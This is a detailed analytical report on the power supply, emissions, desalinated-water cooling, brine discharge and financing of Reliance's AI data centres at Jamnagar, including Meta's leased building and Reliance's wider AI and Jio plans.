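With cooling, the whole 44 MW project would use about 57 MW, or 4% of the refinery's load. Jamnagar could easily provide that from existing sources. The simplest source is the national grid. Coal generates roughly 70% of India's electricity, and a larger share after dark. Diesel generators, the usual backup at data centres, are for short emergencies and would be far too expensive to run every night.

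The refinery's own power plant could also supply the data centre. Reliance built gasifiers at Jamnagar to turn petroleum coke, a solid, carbon-rich residue of refining, into a synthetic gas that can replace natural gas in the complex, including in its gas turbines. The regulator's documents do not give the power plant's size or fuel mix, so its emissions are uncertain.

Coke is currently much cheaper than natural gas. On the October call, Srinivas Tuttagunta, who reported on refining, put gas at about $30 per million British thermal units and coke in the high single digits. An efficient gas turbine needs about 7 million British thermal units to generate a megawatt-hour, so the gas alone would cost $210, more than four times the $50 assumed for Meta's electricity. Gasification wastes some of the energy in coke, but at $8 per million units, coke would still cost well under half as much as gas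 for the same electricity. The refinery's cheapest power at night could therefore be among the most polluting.

The battery factory has more time to start production before Meta's building opens. If the building opens in June 2028 and Reliance meets its current dates, the factory will have been making cells for at least six months. If the factory is delayed by another year, it will make its first cells at about the same time as the building opens. In that case, running the building on grid power for 15 hours a day would emit about 840,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at India's average of roughly 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Neither company has said publicly whether Meta could refuse grid power or delay moving in.

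### Three meanings of "powered by renewable energy"

A company can use the phrase for very different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the company does | What runs the computers at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly supply | Matches its use with renewable power in every hour, from plants that can deliver to the site | Batteries, wind or another renewable source |
| Annual matching | Buys as much renewable electricity over the year as it uses | Whatever the grid is running, in India mostly coal |
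| Certificates alone | Buys proof that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable power for each one it uses | The same grid mix |

Hourly supply is the hardest to achieve because it requires storage or several kinds of generation. A solar farm of about 870 MW without batteries would let Meta match its use over a year, even though the building would run on other power for 15 hours a day. Certificates separate the environmental claim from the electricity. If each one cost $4, Meta could cover 1.91 TWh for less than $8 million, compared with about $96 million for the electricity itself.

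The arrangements overlap in practice because companies often use certificates to track annual matching. Certificates are also necessary to prevent double counting. If Reliance uses a megawatt-hour from Kutch to meet the refinery's renewable obligation, Meta should not be able to claim it too.

Reliance has promised to run its own AI infrastructure "entirely" on "solar generation from the Kutch renewable platform". This seems to mean supplying power from Kutch every hour, and the batteries make sense only if Reliance wants that power after dark. But Reliance has not published an hourly target or said how it would measure one. Meta says only that Reliance will support the building with renewable energy. Meta's global goal of matching all its operations with 100% clean and renewable energy allows annual matching.

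Google has set itself the stricter goal of running on carbon-free energy in every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. A cloud region at Jamnagar that ran on coal power at night would count against that goal, which might give Reliance another reason to provide adequate storage.

### Meta's wind and solar contracts in other states

Meta announced nearly 1 GW of renewable energy contracts in India on the same day as the lease, but these are not the building's power supply. They are separate agreements with other companies, and all the projects are outside Gujarat.

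| Supplier | Capacity | Where the projects are |
|---|---|---|
| CleanMax | 837 MW of new solar and wind | Rajasthan and Karnataka |
| Fourth Partner Energy | 88 MW of new solar and wind | Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh |

Meta's contracts total 925 MW. At an average capacity factor of 30%, which allows for some wind, the projects would generate about 2.4 TWh a year, more than Meta's building would use at full load. Meta could therefore match the building's consumption on paper without taking any electricity from Kutch, but it has not said that it will. It linked the contracts to its growing infrastructure in India and to its "value chain emissions", meaning those of suppliers and other businesses it deals with.

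The announcement also did not say whether Meta would take the electricity itself or only the certificates. Rajasthan borders Gujarat, and India has a single national grid, so a solar farm in Rajasthan has some physical connection to Jamnagar. But it adds nothing to Jamnagar's supply at night, and during the day it can contribute only if the transmission lines have room to carry its power out of the state. Solar farms in Rajasthan have had to cut their midday output because the lines were full.

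Critics of annual matching say that companies use this kind of distant, daytime power to claim clean operations while their computers still depend on fossil fuels. Xu, Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University tested annual matching in a 2024 paper in *Joule*, using a model of part of the American grid. They found that it did very little to cut long-run emissions, because corporate buyers mostly paid for cheap solar and wind that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions more but cost more, because buyers had to pay for storage and other ways to cover the hours when solar and wind fell short.

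Meta responds that it pays for new projects, and that where and when they generate power matters less than the emissions they avoid. It belongs to the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that wants carbon accounting to reward clean power wherever it displaces the most fossil fuel. On this view, a wind farm that replaces coal power in Karnataka may cut emissions more than a battery at Jamnagar, and forcing every company to match its electricity use hour by hour would waste money. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting, sided with the critics in October 2025 by proposing hourly matching with power that could reach the buyer.

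Meta's argument is stronger in India than the American model would suggest. In 2025 more than 40 GW of Indian renewable projects had won government auctions but had not found buyers for their electricity, so a company willing to sign a long contract could determine whether a project went ahead. But many state utilities were reluctant to buy because they already had enough solar at midday and needed power in the evening. Another daytime solar contract does little to meet that evening demand. The wind in Meta's portfolio helps more, but Meta has not published the split between wind and solar.

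## Cooling with desalinated seawater

Reliance and Meta have promised to cool Meta's building with desalinated seawater, but have not published a cooling design or a volume of water. Cooling the building by evaporation all year would take about 7.3 million litres of water a day. That is probably a little over 2% of what the refinery's desalination plants can produce, so water supply should not limit this building, though it could limit a much larger campus.

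### How heat leaves an AI data centre

A processor turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Older data centres remove this heat by blowing cold air through the servers, but air carries too little heat for an AI rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts. Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* describes liquid cooling, including systems that bring the liquid directly to the chip, as increasingly vital for such dense equipment.

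1. Liquid flows through a metal plate on top of each chip and warms up.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate loop of water that runs through the building. The two liquids never mix, which keeps the narrow channels at the chips clean.
3. The building's loop carries the heat outdoors, to a cooling tower or a dry cooler.

A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which cools the rest. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes. The loops inside the building keep the same liquid for years, so the tower consumes nearly all the water. The operator must also drain some of the tower's water regularly, because evaporation leaves minerals behind.

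A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air, but a cooling tower can, down to a limit called the wet-bulb temperature. This limit is far below the air temperature on a dry day and close to it on a humid one. Jamnagar has hot, fairly dry spells before the monsoon and cooler, very humid air during it.

On a dry afternoon at 40°C, a dry cooler might supply water at 47°C and a tower at about 30°C. On a humid monsoon day at 32°C, the dry cooler might supply it at 39°C and the tower at 32°C. Many liquid-cooled AI racks accept water at 40°C or slightly more, so a tower could probably cool the chips in every season. A building with dry coolers would also need chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, on the hottest afternoons. Some equipment in the halls still needs cold air, which usually requires chillers with either system.

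Dry coolers also use more electricity in hotter weather, because their fans have to move more air. According to TechTarget's *Liquid and dry cooling in a water stressed world*, a fan that doubles its speed draws eight times the power.

### What "cooled with desalinated seawater" could mean

Cooling with desalinated seawater could mean cooling towers that evaporate millions of litres a day, or a closed loop that Reliance fills once and occasionally tops up.

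Reliance probably plans to cool the campus by evaporating water for at least part of the year. The company listed "water availability" among the site's advantages for large data centres, which would hardly matter for a closed cooling loop that needs filling only once. Air cooling is also an option on the Indian coast. The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026) reported in October that the Visakhapatnam campuses planned with Google would use it.

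Raw seawater would work poorly in a cooling tower. *India's data centres look to the salty seas*, an article in the brokerage Zerodha's newsletter The Daily Brief, explains that salt corrodes the metal, minerals form crusts in the pipes and marine organisms clog the equipment. A data centre can instead pump seawater once through corrosion-resistant heat exchangers and return it to the sea, as Google does at Hamina in Finland. Cooling Meta's building this way would take about 650,000 cubic metres a day if the water returned 7°C warmer. This is 90 times the volume needed for evaporative cooling, and the warm water would flow into a gulf with coral reefs.

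### How much water Meta's building might need

At full load, Meta's computers would use 1.47 TWh of electricity a year. If the cooling system evaporated 1.8 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour, it would consume about 2.6 billion litres a year, or 7.3 million litres a day. Google's data centres worldwide consumed 31 billion litres in 2024, according to The Daily Brief, so this building would consume about a twelfth as much.

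The often-quoted rate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour is an older industry average and a reasonable upper estimate for evaporation. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 litres. The other 0.3 litres would remove 20% more heat, from chillers, pumps and electrical losses. A real tower would evaporate somewhat less because the air also carries away some heat directly.

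Recent averages are much lower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water and used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, or less than 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. Meta has reported about 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour for its own data centres in recent years. Those averages include many sites in cool places that need little or no evaporative cooling, so Jamnagar could easily exceed them.

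Draining the tower would add to the total. Desalinated water contains few minerals, so the operator can recirculate it for longer before draining it. If the minerals could reach ten times their original concentration, the tower would need about 8.1 million litres a day, of which 0.8 million would be drained.

Reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt, can produce a cubic metre (1,000 litres) of water with about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At that rate, desalinating Meta's 7.3 million litres would take about 9 GWh a year, or 0.5% of the building's total electricity. The Daily Brief gives a higher range of 4 to 5 kilowatt-hours, which would raise the share to as much as 0.7%.

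The lower rate is plausible for Jamnagar's reverse-osmosis plant because it was designed to recover energy from its waste brine. Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliance expands desalination plant at Jamnagar refinery* (2014) reported that the American company Energy Recovery had shipped pressure exchangers for the plant, which use the pressure of the outgoing brine to pressurise incoming seawater.

A closed loop would change the water figures completely.

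| Cooling design for Meta's building | Evaporation per kWh of computing | Average water use a day | Electricity for desalination a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporation all year | 1.8 litres | 7.3 million litres | 9 GWh |
| Evaporation for a quarter of the year | 0.45 litres | 1.8 million litres | 2 GWh |
| Meta's recent average for its own sites | 0.2 litres | 0.8 million litres | 1 GWh |
| Closed loop with dry coolers all year | Almost none | Occasional top-ups | Almost none |

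But dry cooling, which would save the water, could use more electricity than desalination. Under the 1.8-litre assumption, desalination adds about 0.006 to the building's PUE. If dry coolers and their chillers raised the PUE by 0.05, they would use an extra 74 GWh a year, eight times as much as desalination. That electricity would cost about $3.7 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour.

The Daily Brief puts the cost of desalinated water at $0.50 to $1.50 a cubic metre, or $1.3 million to $4 million a year for the full 2.6 billion litres. Evaporation could therefore be cheaper even with desalinated water, although the margin depends on an assumed PUE penalty. Either cost is small compared with the roughly $96 million Meta would pay for electricity. A mixed system that evaporated water only in hot weather would cut the annual total, but Reliance would still need enough supply or storage for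 days when the towers ran at full capacity.

### The refinery's desalination plants

Reliance has desalinated seawater at Jamnagar since the late 1990s, using two processes. In multi-effect distillation, steam boils a thin film of seawater, and the vapour from that film heats the next one at a lower pressure. Repeating this many times produces very pure water from one supply of steam. The newer plant uses reverse osmosis, which needs no boiling.

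*Gujarat Reliance Desalination Plant (India)*, by the Israeli supplier IDE Technologies, lists 134,400 cubic metres a day of distillation capacity, opened in stages between 1998 and 2015. *Oil & Gas Journal* gave a higher figure, 160,000, for 2014. Reliance ordered the reverse-osmosis plant, with a capacity of 168,000 cubic metres a day, in 2013, according to *Refinery to add SWRO to its MED capacity* (2013). Nguyen (2017), a manager at Bechtel, the American engineering company that worked on the plant, gave the same figure for its output.

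Distillation and reverse osmosis together probably provide about 300,000 cubic metres of desalinated water a day, or less if Reliance has retired some of the distillation units. *Oil & Gas Journal* said the expansion would switch the site from distillation to reverse osmosis, but IDE Technologies still lists distillation units that opened in 2015. The journal also reported a planned total of 400,000 cubic metres a day, but the capacities that the suppliers list add up to less.

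At the upper estimate, Meta's building would need 7,300 cubic metres of water a day. The petroleum-coke gasifiers beside the refinery need 14 times as much, or 103,200 cubic metres a day (Reliance Syngas, *Environment Clearance Compliance & Monitoring Report*, 2023).

It is less clear whether the plants have water to spare. Nguyen wrote that they produced enough surplus for a 1,600-acre green belt and a very large mango farm. Reliance Industries' *Natural Capital* reports that the company's hydrocarbon businesses as a whole withdrew 228.5 million cubic metres of water in FY26. Of this, 47%, or about 294,000 cubic metres a day, was "seawater/desalinated water". If most of that was desalinated water at Jamnagar, the plants were running close to their limit, but if the figure includes seawater before treatment, they were producing much less.

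The Daily Brief wrote in July that the refinery's desalination infrastructure "now" extends to the data-centre campus, but gave no source. Neither Reliance nor Meta has announced such a connection. If Reliance needs a new desalination plant for Meta, it shouldn't be a serious obstacle. The Daily Brief puts construction costs at $1,000 to $2,500 per cubic metre of daily capacity, so a plant producing 8,000 cubic metres a day would cost $8 million to $20 million, while the data-centre building might cost more than $1 billion.

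A 3 GW campus with the same PUE and evaporation rate as Meta's building would need about 100,000 cubic metres of water a day, a third of the estimated existing desalination capacity. Reliance's planned hydrogen production would also draw on this supply. Splitting water takes at least nine litres per kilogram of hydrogen, so making 3 million tonnes a year would require at least another 74,000 cubic metres a day. Reliance would almost certainly need new desalination plants to supply both.

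The type of desalination plant also affects the emissions from cooling. Solar power from Kutch could run reverse osmosis, but distillation plants at refineries usually run on low-pressure steam. Water from those plants would therefore depend partly on the refinery's fossil fuels, even if the data centre itself ran on renewable power.

The sea is a reliable source in a drought, but an oil spill could force Reliance to close the intake, and tankers bring much of India's crude through the Gulf of Kutch. The site has storm-water ponds that hold about 1.56 million cubic metres, enough to supply Meta for more than 200 days at the upper estimate of its demand. But the ponds depend on the monsoon, and Reliance already reuses their water.

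### Would desalination spare fresh water?

Jamnagar is dry for most of the year and depends heavily on a short monsoon. India usually plans for 135 litres per person a day in cities, so 7.3 million litres would supply about 54,000 people. Using seawater should avoid taking that much from rivers, reservoirs or wells.

The saving is less certain if Reliance diverts water from its existing plants. Reliance told the environment ministry in its *Half Yearly Compliance Report* (2024) that it used no groundwater and had installed desalination plants to meet the refinery's entire demand. But it also said that it received water from the Narmada, a large river that supplies much of Gujarat through canals and pipelines. If Meta took desalinated water that the refinery now uses, and the refinery replaced it with river water, the data centre would increase demand on the Narmada even though it used only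 desalinated water itself.

A new desalination unit or unused capacity at the existing ones would avoid this problem. To show that the project spares fresh water, Reliance would need to publish how much river water the whole Jamnagar complex takes before and after the data centre opens.

### Brine and the marine park

Desalination leaves brine that is saltier than the sea. The coast near the refinery includes India's first marine national park, created in the early 1980s to protect coral reefs, mangroves and other marine life. Too much salt or heat can harm corals. The gulf is already saltier than the open ocean because it is partly enclosed and loses a lot of water to evaporation, but its strong tides help dilute what companies discharge.

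Reliance Syngas operates a desalination unit that makes 18,240 cubic metres of fresh water a day and returns 41,760 cubic metres of brine about 1.4 times as salty as the intake. That is 2.3 litres of brine for each litre of fresh water. At that ratio, meeting Meta's upper estimate would add nearly 17 million litres of brine a day. A reverse-osmosis plant that turned 40% of its intake into fresh water would produce about 11 million litres a day, but that brine would be about 1.7 times as salty as seawater.

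For comparison, the neighbouring refinery at Vadinar discharges 74 million litres of desalination waste a day, according to its owner, Nayara Energy (2026). Meta's building would therefore add fairly little brine to a coast that already receives a lot. If it took its water from Reliance's existing plants without raising their output, it would add no desalination brine, only the salty water drained from the cooling towers.

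Reliance discharges brine through a diffuser, a pipe with many openings that mixes it with the sea. The National Institute of Oceanography, a government research institute, helped choose the location and periodically studies marine life there. Reliance also checks the temperature and salinity of the water it returns. It says it has planted 875 acres of mangroves. The government asked Reliance Syngas to consider making salt from the brine, but the company concluded this wasn't feasible.

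These measures address the refinery's own discharge, but the combined effect of all the industry around the gulf is a harder problem. The environment ministry approved an earlier refinery expansion on the condition that Reliance follow a state study of how much development the Gulf of Kutch could bear. According to Reliance's 2024 filing, the Gujarat government had no such study when the company asked for it. Without one, it is difficult to judge whether even a small extra discharge is acceptable. The filing is Reliance's own account, and the ministry's form carries a warning not to treat it as a finding of compliance.

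### Clearances and local reaction

Reliance has not announced an environmental clearance for Meta's building. Its *Business Responsibility & Sustainability Report 2025-26* lists four projects for which the company carried out environmental impact assessments that year. They include a silicon plant at Jamnagar but no data centre, although Mukesh Ambani said in February 2026 that data-centre construction had started there.

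Reliance may still have permission to build. The report covers one year, which ended before the Meta lease, and Reliance may have obtained a clearance earlier or through another group company. India has also generally regulated data centres as large buildings, many of which need a clearance but not a full impact assessment. Reliance Jamnagar Infrastructure's *Consolidated EIA document with Clarifications & Additional information* (2009) already covered a desalination plant for the industrial zone beside the refinery. If Reliance supplied Meta from existing plants, it might argue that its current permits were enough. A new seawater intake or brine outfall would be more likely to need a fresh review.

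In the same sustainability report, Reliance classes the Jamnagar complex as a marine operation in or near an ecologically sensitive area, and says the complex complies with its environmental conditions. The company lists only one site as water-stressed, a fuel depot at Rewari in northern India.

The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* reported that activists accused the state authority of rushing the environmental clearance for Google's project at Visakhapatnam and demanded a new assessment by the national government, with public consultation. No similar campaign against the Jamnagar data centres seems to have attracted wide attention by early December 2026. Residents and fishing communities may still have concerns, but without a published cooling design, they have little specific to support or oppose.

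## Reliance's AI plans beyond Jamnagar

Reliance owns a third of a data-centre company that opened a 20 MW building in Chennai in 2024 and plans 1 GW of capacity at Visakhapatnam by 2030. The Visakhapatnam plan has progressed little beyond a memorandum of understanding. Mukesh Ambani has also pledged ₹10 lakh crore (about $110 billion) over seven years for AI and its infrastructure, which is roughly what the whole group would spend on capital projects in that time even without the pledge.

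### Digital Connexion in Chennai, Mumbai and Visakhapatnam

Digital Connexion is a data-centre joint venture between Reliance, the Canadian investor Brookfield and the American data-centre company Digital Realty. Each partner owns one-third, according to White & Case, the law firm that advised Brookfield when Reliance joined. Digital Connexion leases space to cloud companies and other businesses, and it is "carrier-neutral", so tenants can use any telecoms company, not only Jio.

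The Chennai building has 20 MW of IT load on a campus with room for 100 MW, according to Digital Realty's January 2024 announcement, carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Reliance's share of that building is less than 7 MW. Blackridge Research's *Digital Connexion Announces $11 Billion Investment for 1GW AI-Native Data Center* says the venture is building a second site at Chandivali in Mumbai. Chennai was still the venture's only working facility when it announced the Visakhapatnam plan in November 2025, according to w.media's *Digital Connexion to invest US$ 11 billion*.

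The Visakhapatnam campus would be 50 times as large. The business website Verdict reported that Digital Connexion signed a memorandum with the Andhra Pradesh Economic Development Board to invest $11 billion by 2030 in 1 GW of capacity on 400 acres. The state government gave the same cost and size, according to LexisNexis' *Reliance JV to invest $11 billion in AI centre in Andhra Pradesh*. Such a memorandum normally records the two sides' intentions and doesn't oblige the company to build.

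The budget is $11 million per megawatt, slightly above the usual cost of a data centre without processors, so tenants would have to supply their own. Reliance's one-third share would be about $3.7 billion. If the venture borrowed 60% to 70% of the total, as data-centre developers often do, each partner would put in $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion.

Construction World's *Digital Connexion To Invest USD 11 Billion In Vizag AI Data Centres* mentions that Reliance announced a modular 1 GW AI data centre of its own on 14 November 2025, less than two weeks before the memorandum. This is probably the same project as the one in the memorandum, since the sizes match and the dates are so close. If it is a separate site, Reliance would have to pay for all of it. It is safer to count one project until one of the companies says there are two.

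There is little sign of progress in 2026. In June, *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Guru Srikanth, 2026) still listed Reliance among the companies with investment "proposals" for the area, while the state government set out the transmission lines needed to supply them. In October, Reliance's finance chief, V. Srikanth, left Visakhapatnam out of his list of upcoming capital projects. This omission is weaker evidence here than it was for the Google region, because a one-third-owned venture pays for its own construction and its spending would not normally appear in Reliance's accounts. Still, finishing 1 GW by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 250 MW a year from now on, while Reliance has allowed two years for Meta's 168 MW.

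### Inference closer to the user

Ambani's 2024 plan for Jamnagar also included small inference sites at other Reliance locations across India. In June 2026 Akash Ambani called this "network-edge AI inference", meaning processors inside Jio's network, near its customers. He said it would bring advanced AI to cheap devices. A JioBharat phone costs ₹999 (about $10) and could not run a useful model, so the model would have to run on the network's processors. Reliance has not said how many sites it will build or how large they will be.

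The most specific use so far is an assistant inside ordinary phone calls. According to Reliance Industries, customers will be able to say "Hey Jio" during a call and have the assistant transcribe it, summarise it or order food. Akash Ambani promised that it would launch by the end of 2026 for all of Jio's customers, who make 20 billion minutes of calls a day.

If the assistant joined 1% of those minutes, it would average 139,000 calls at once, and perhaps three times as many in the busiest hour. If one GPU could handle 200 conversations at once, Jio would need about 2,100 GPUs for that hour, or a tenth of the estimated first fleet at Jamnagar.

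Speech is one of the few uses where distance from the data centre matters. A signal might take 30 milliseconds to travel from Kolkata to Jamnagar and back, and people usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation. But spreading GPUs over many small sites is expensive, because each site needs spare capacity for its own busiest hour. Reliance will probably keep its larger models at Jamnagar and use the edge sites for speech recognition and small models.

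### How much of the ₹10 lakh crore is new?

Mukesh Ambani pledged at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that Jio and Reliance would invest ₹10 lakh crore (10 trillion rupees) over seven years, starting that year. The money would go into gigawatt-scale data centres, green power and a national edge-computing network.

| Capital spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| The pledge, per year | ₹1,42,857 crore |
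| The whole group in FY26 | ₹1,44,271 crore |
| The whole group, yearly average over the last five years | ₹1,29,686 crore |
| The whole group over seven years at the FY26 rate | ₹10,09,897 crore |

To keep the promise without spending more than it does now, Reliance would have to count everything it builds, including shops, chemical plants and soft-drink factories, which wouldn't be reasonable. If the whole pledge were new money, the group's capital spending would double to about ₹2,87,000 crore a year. The September 2026 quarter was Reliance's best ever, and four quarters like it would bring in only about ₹2,50,000 crore of EBITDA, before tax and interest.

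The pledge probably includes a good deal that Reliance had already planned. The Kutch solar project and the panel and battery factories all fit under "green power", and Reliance announced its new energy programme in 2021.

Eight months after the pledge, Srikanth described capital spending as "almost flat" and gave no total for the coming year. At the costs used earlier, the three projects on his list (the 44 MW, the 120 MW and the hyperscaler's building) would cost $5.5 billion to $6.6 billion, or 5% to 6% of the pledge. The full Kutch project, with 18 GW of panels and about 49 GWh of batteries, might add $14 billion. More than four-fifths of the $110 billion would still have no identified use.

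A full 3 GW campus at Jamnagar could use most of the pledged money. The buildings would cost $20 billion to $30 billion by the 2025 press estimate, and processors for 2.3 GW of IT load would cost about $46 billion. With Kutch, the total would be $80 billion to $90 billion. The pledge is therefore a plausible budget for the largest version of the campus if Reliance buys the chips itself. Reliance will need far less if it fills the campus with tenants like Meta, which bring their own chips.

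The pledge has no yearly targets, and Reliance can slow down at any time. In Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director’s Statement*, dated 27 May, Ambani wrote about Reliance Intelligence but did not repeat the amount.

### Paying for it, and the Jio listing

In the same statement, Ambani said Reliance was funding its ambitions through "strong internal accruals", meaning profits kept in the business. It also has plenty of room to borrow. In October Srikanth gave a debt ratio of about 0.47, apparently net debt divided by annualised EBITDA, which would put net debt at around ₹1,17,000 crore ($12 billion). S&P and Moody's both rate Reliance two notches above the Indian government.

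The oil business is also earning more. Srikanth said its EBITDA was running at more than ₹80,000 crore a year, about ₹20,000 crore ($2.1 billion) above FY26. That increase alone could pay for Meta's building, but it equals only 14% of one year's spending under the pledge.

The listing of Jio Platforms in the last week of October looks like another source of money. The shares began trading 26.7% above the offer price. If the first-day value of almost $137 billion includes that gain, the offering valued the company at about $108 billion. Indian rules let a company of this size list by selling as little as 2.5% of its shares, which would have raised about $2.7 billion.

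Even if all of that went to data centres, it would cover only a fortieth of the pledge. It probably won't, because money from new shares belongs to Jio Platforms, while the parent company or Reliance Intelligence is supposed to pay for the data centres and GPUs. Thakur told analysts that most of Jio's own capital spending was over, and neither he nor Srikanth linked the listing to data centres on the October call.

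The listing may help more indirectly, because Reliance still owns roughly two-thirds of Jio Platforms and can now sell shares at a public price or borrow against them. At the first-day value, 1% of Jio Platforms was worth about $1.4 billion, close to the middle of the estimates for Meta's building.

But the listing also makes it harder to shift costs within the group. If Jio leases GPUs from its parent at too high a price, Jio's other shareholders lose, and if the price is too low, Reliance's shareholders lose. Indian listing rules require a shareholder vote on large deals between related companies and bar the related parties from voting.

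### How Reliance Intelligence means to earn money

The Daily Brief's *Reliance takes big swings this quarter* explained in 2025 that Jio would sell Reliance Intelligence's AI tools to its customers, and that Reliance Intelligence might also sell capacity to outside companies.

| Source of income | Who would pay | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre space | Hyperscalers | Meta has signed a lease |
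| GPU time | Businesses, government and Jio | No outside customer named |
| The joint venture with Meta | Indian businesses | Formed, with no published revenue |
| AI services in 22 languages | Not stated | Announced without prices |
| Free Gemini for Jio users | Google, for now | Available |

#### The joint venture with Meta

Reliance's joint venture with Meta sells businesses AI tools built on Meta's Llama models. Reliance Intelligence owns 70% and Meta 30%, and the two committed an initial ₹855 crore (about $100 million at the time). A bank might use the tools to adapt a model to its own documents and answer customers' questions without sending the data abroad.

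At $20 million per megawatt, $100 million would buy processors for only 5 MW, so the venture will have to rent most of its computing. If it rents from Reliance Intelligence, Reliance earns rent on the GPUs as well as its majority share of the venture's profits. Because Reliance has to share the profits with Meta but not the rent, it has a reason to charge the venture more. Meta presumably negotiated some protection against that.

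Meta gains less from the venture's profits than from having Indian companies build on Llama. If Meta stopped releasing good open models, the venture could switch to another developer's models, but Meta would have much less reason to stay in the venture.

#### Services in 22 languages

Reliance has announced five AI services. JioBharatIQ is a general assistant, AI Vyapar is for small merchants, and the other three cover health (JioHealthIQ), education (JioLearnIQ) and farming (JioKrishiIQ). Reliance is designing them for 22 Indian languages, the number listed in India's constitution. Akash Ambani contrasted this with global companies that "build in English and translate later".

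Good support for all 22 languages would be an advantage, but some, such as Bodo and Santali, have very little text to train a model on. Indian languages can also cost more to serve because many models break words in Indian scripts into more tokens than English words. If a reply in Tamil takes twice as many tokens, a GPU can serve about half as many people. A model with a vocabulary designed for Indian languages would reduce the problem, but Reliance has not said which models it will use.

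It also hasn't said who will pay. Jio Platforms earned an average of ₹218.8 ($2.31) a month from each customer in the September quarter, so an expensive subscription would be hard to sell. If one customer in ten paid an extra ₹50 a month, Jio would earn about ₹3,250 crore ($343 million) more a year. That is nearly twice the estimated yearly loss of value on the first 44 MW of processors, but well below the $480 million for the 120 MW. Jio could instead include AI in its more expensive plans, or earn commission when an assistant orders food or books a taxi.

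#### Free Gemini

Jio's offer of Google AI Pro, the paid version of Gemini, gives some idea of how far AI prices exceed what Indians spend. Google and Reliance launched the offer in October 2025, giving users 18 months free, and valued it at ₹35,100 per user. That is ₹1,950 a month, nine times what Jio earns from an average customer.

The first users' free period should end in spring 2027. Few of them are likely to pay the full price, though some may take a cheaper plan. Reliance uses the offer to keep customers and move them to better phone plans, but it also gets them used to a Google product that competes with JioBharatIQ.

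### Can AI get cheap the way Jio's data did?

Akash Ambani promised in June that Reliance would make AI "dramatically more affordable" in India by the end of the decade, as Outlook Business reported, and compared this with what Jio did for mobile data. India's telecoms regulator put the average price of a gigabyte at about ₹270 in 2014 and about ₹12 in 2018, two years after Jio launched.

Jio was able to drive the price down partly because its 4G-only network carried phone calls as data, so it had no older equipment to maintain. Reliance also spent well over a lakh crore rupees before it had any paying customers, and its oil business could support the losses. Once the towers, fibre and radio spectrum were in place, carrying another gigabyte cost almost nothing, so it made sense to give the service away for months to fill the network. Rivals had to match the prices, and several merged or went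 bankrupt.

The average Jio customer now uses 44.2 gigabytes of data a month. Monthly revenue per customer works out to less than ₹5 a gigabyte, 9% lower than a year earlier. The price per gigabyte fell because data use grew faster than the average bill, which rose by 3.5% over the same year.

AI computing also has high fixed costs, so using idle GPUs is nearly free. The difference is that once the GPUs are full, Reliance has to buy more at Nvidia's price. The table uses the assumptions from earlier sections for 1 MW of computing.

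| Cost per year | Amount | How far Reliance controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Processors' loss of value | $4.0 million | Very little, beyond a discount for a large order |
| Building, at 10% of its cost | $0.7 million to $1.0 million | Largely |
| Electricity, at a PUE of 1.3 | $0.6 million | Largely, once Kutch is running |

Even halving the cost of both the building and the electricity would reduce Reliance's total cost by only 12% to 14%. Keeping the GPUs busy 70% of the time instead of 40% would cut the cost of each useful hour by 43%. Jio's half a billion customers are therefore a bigger advantage than cheap solar power, if they use Reliance's own services instead of Gemini.

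At 70% use, a GB300 would cost Reliance about $1.90 an hour, including the building and electricity. Using Reliance's figure for how many H100s a GB300 equals in inference, that is about 53 cents an hour per H100 equivalent. The government's subsidised pool charged an average of about ₹65 (69 cents) an hour for its GPUs in late 2025. Reliance could therefore plausibly match that price without a subsidy, before counting staff and profit. At 40% use, its cost per H100 equivalent would be about 94 cents an hour, which is above the subsidised price.

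Reliance would also find it hard to repeat Jio's success in taking customers from expensive rivals. Indians were paying a lot for data in 2016, but many now get AI for free. In November 2025 OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free in India for a year, and Airtel gave its customers a free year of Perplexity, an AI search service. These companies also have investors or large profits behind them and would not collapse in a price war as small telecoms companies did. Selling to businesses is a better opportunity because they pay for computing.

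Ambani's promise will probably come true in some sense whatever Reliance does, because better chips and smaller models are making AI cheaper everywhere. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later it charged 60 cents for GPT-4o mini, a small model of broadly similar ability. A fairer test in 2030 would be whether Reliance charges Indian businesses less than Google or Amazon would for the same work.

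### Reliance beside its Indian rivals

Reliance is still a small operator of data centres for outside customers. Its clearest holding is a third of the 20 MW in Chennai, while established companies such as STT GDC and NTT each run hundreds of megawatts across India. Jio also has data centres for its own network, but Reliance does not publish their capacity in a comparable form.

Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* lists 322.4 MW under construction and more than 8 GW committed or planned, apparently for the whole country. Reliance's 44 MW and Meta's 168 MW together equal about two-thirds of the construction figure. Knight Frank may not have included either, but they would put Reliance among the country's biggest data-centre builders. Committed or planned capacity is about 25 times the capacity under construction, so Reliance is hardly alone in announcing much more than it is building.

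Business Standard's *India data centre footprint may quadruple to 101 msf by 2030* (2026) reported in August that investment commitments for Indian data centres had passed $300 billion, citing the property consultancy Anarock. A state investment committee approved a 1.25 GW campus at Visakhapatnam, proposed by the property company RMZ and Colt Data Centre Services and costing ₹1.77 lakh crore, according to SSF Global's *RMZ and Colt DCS to develop 1.25 GW hyperscale data centre campus* (2026). That is about $15 million per megawatt, well above Digital Connexion's $11 million, so the two budgets probably cover different things.

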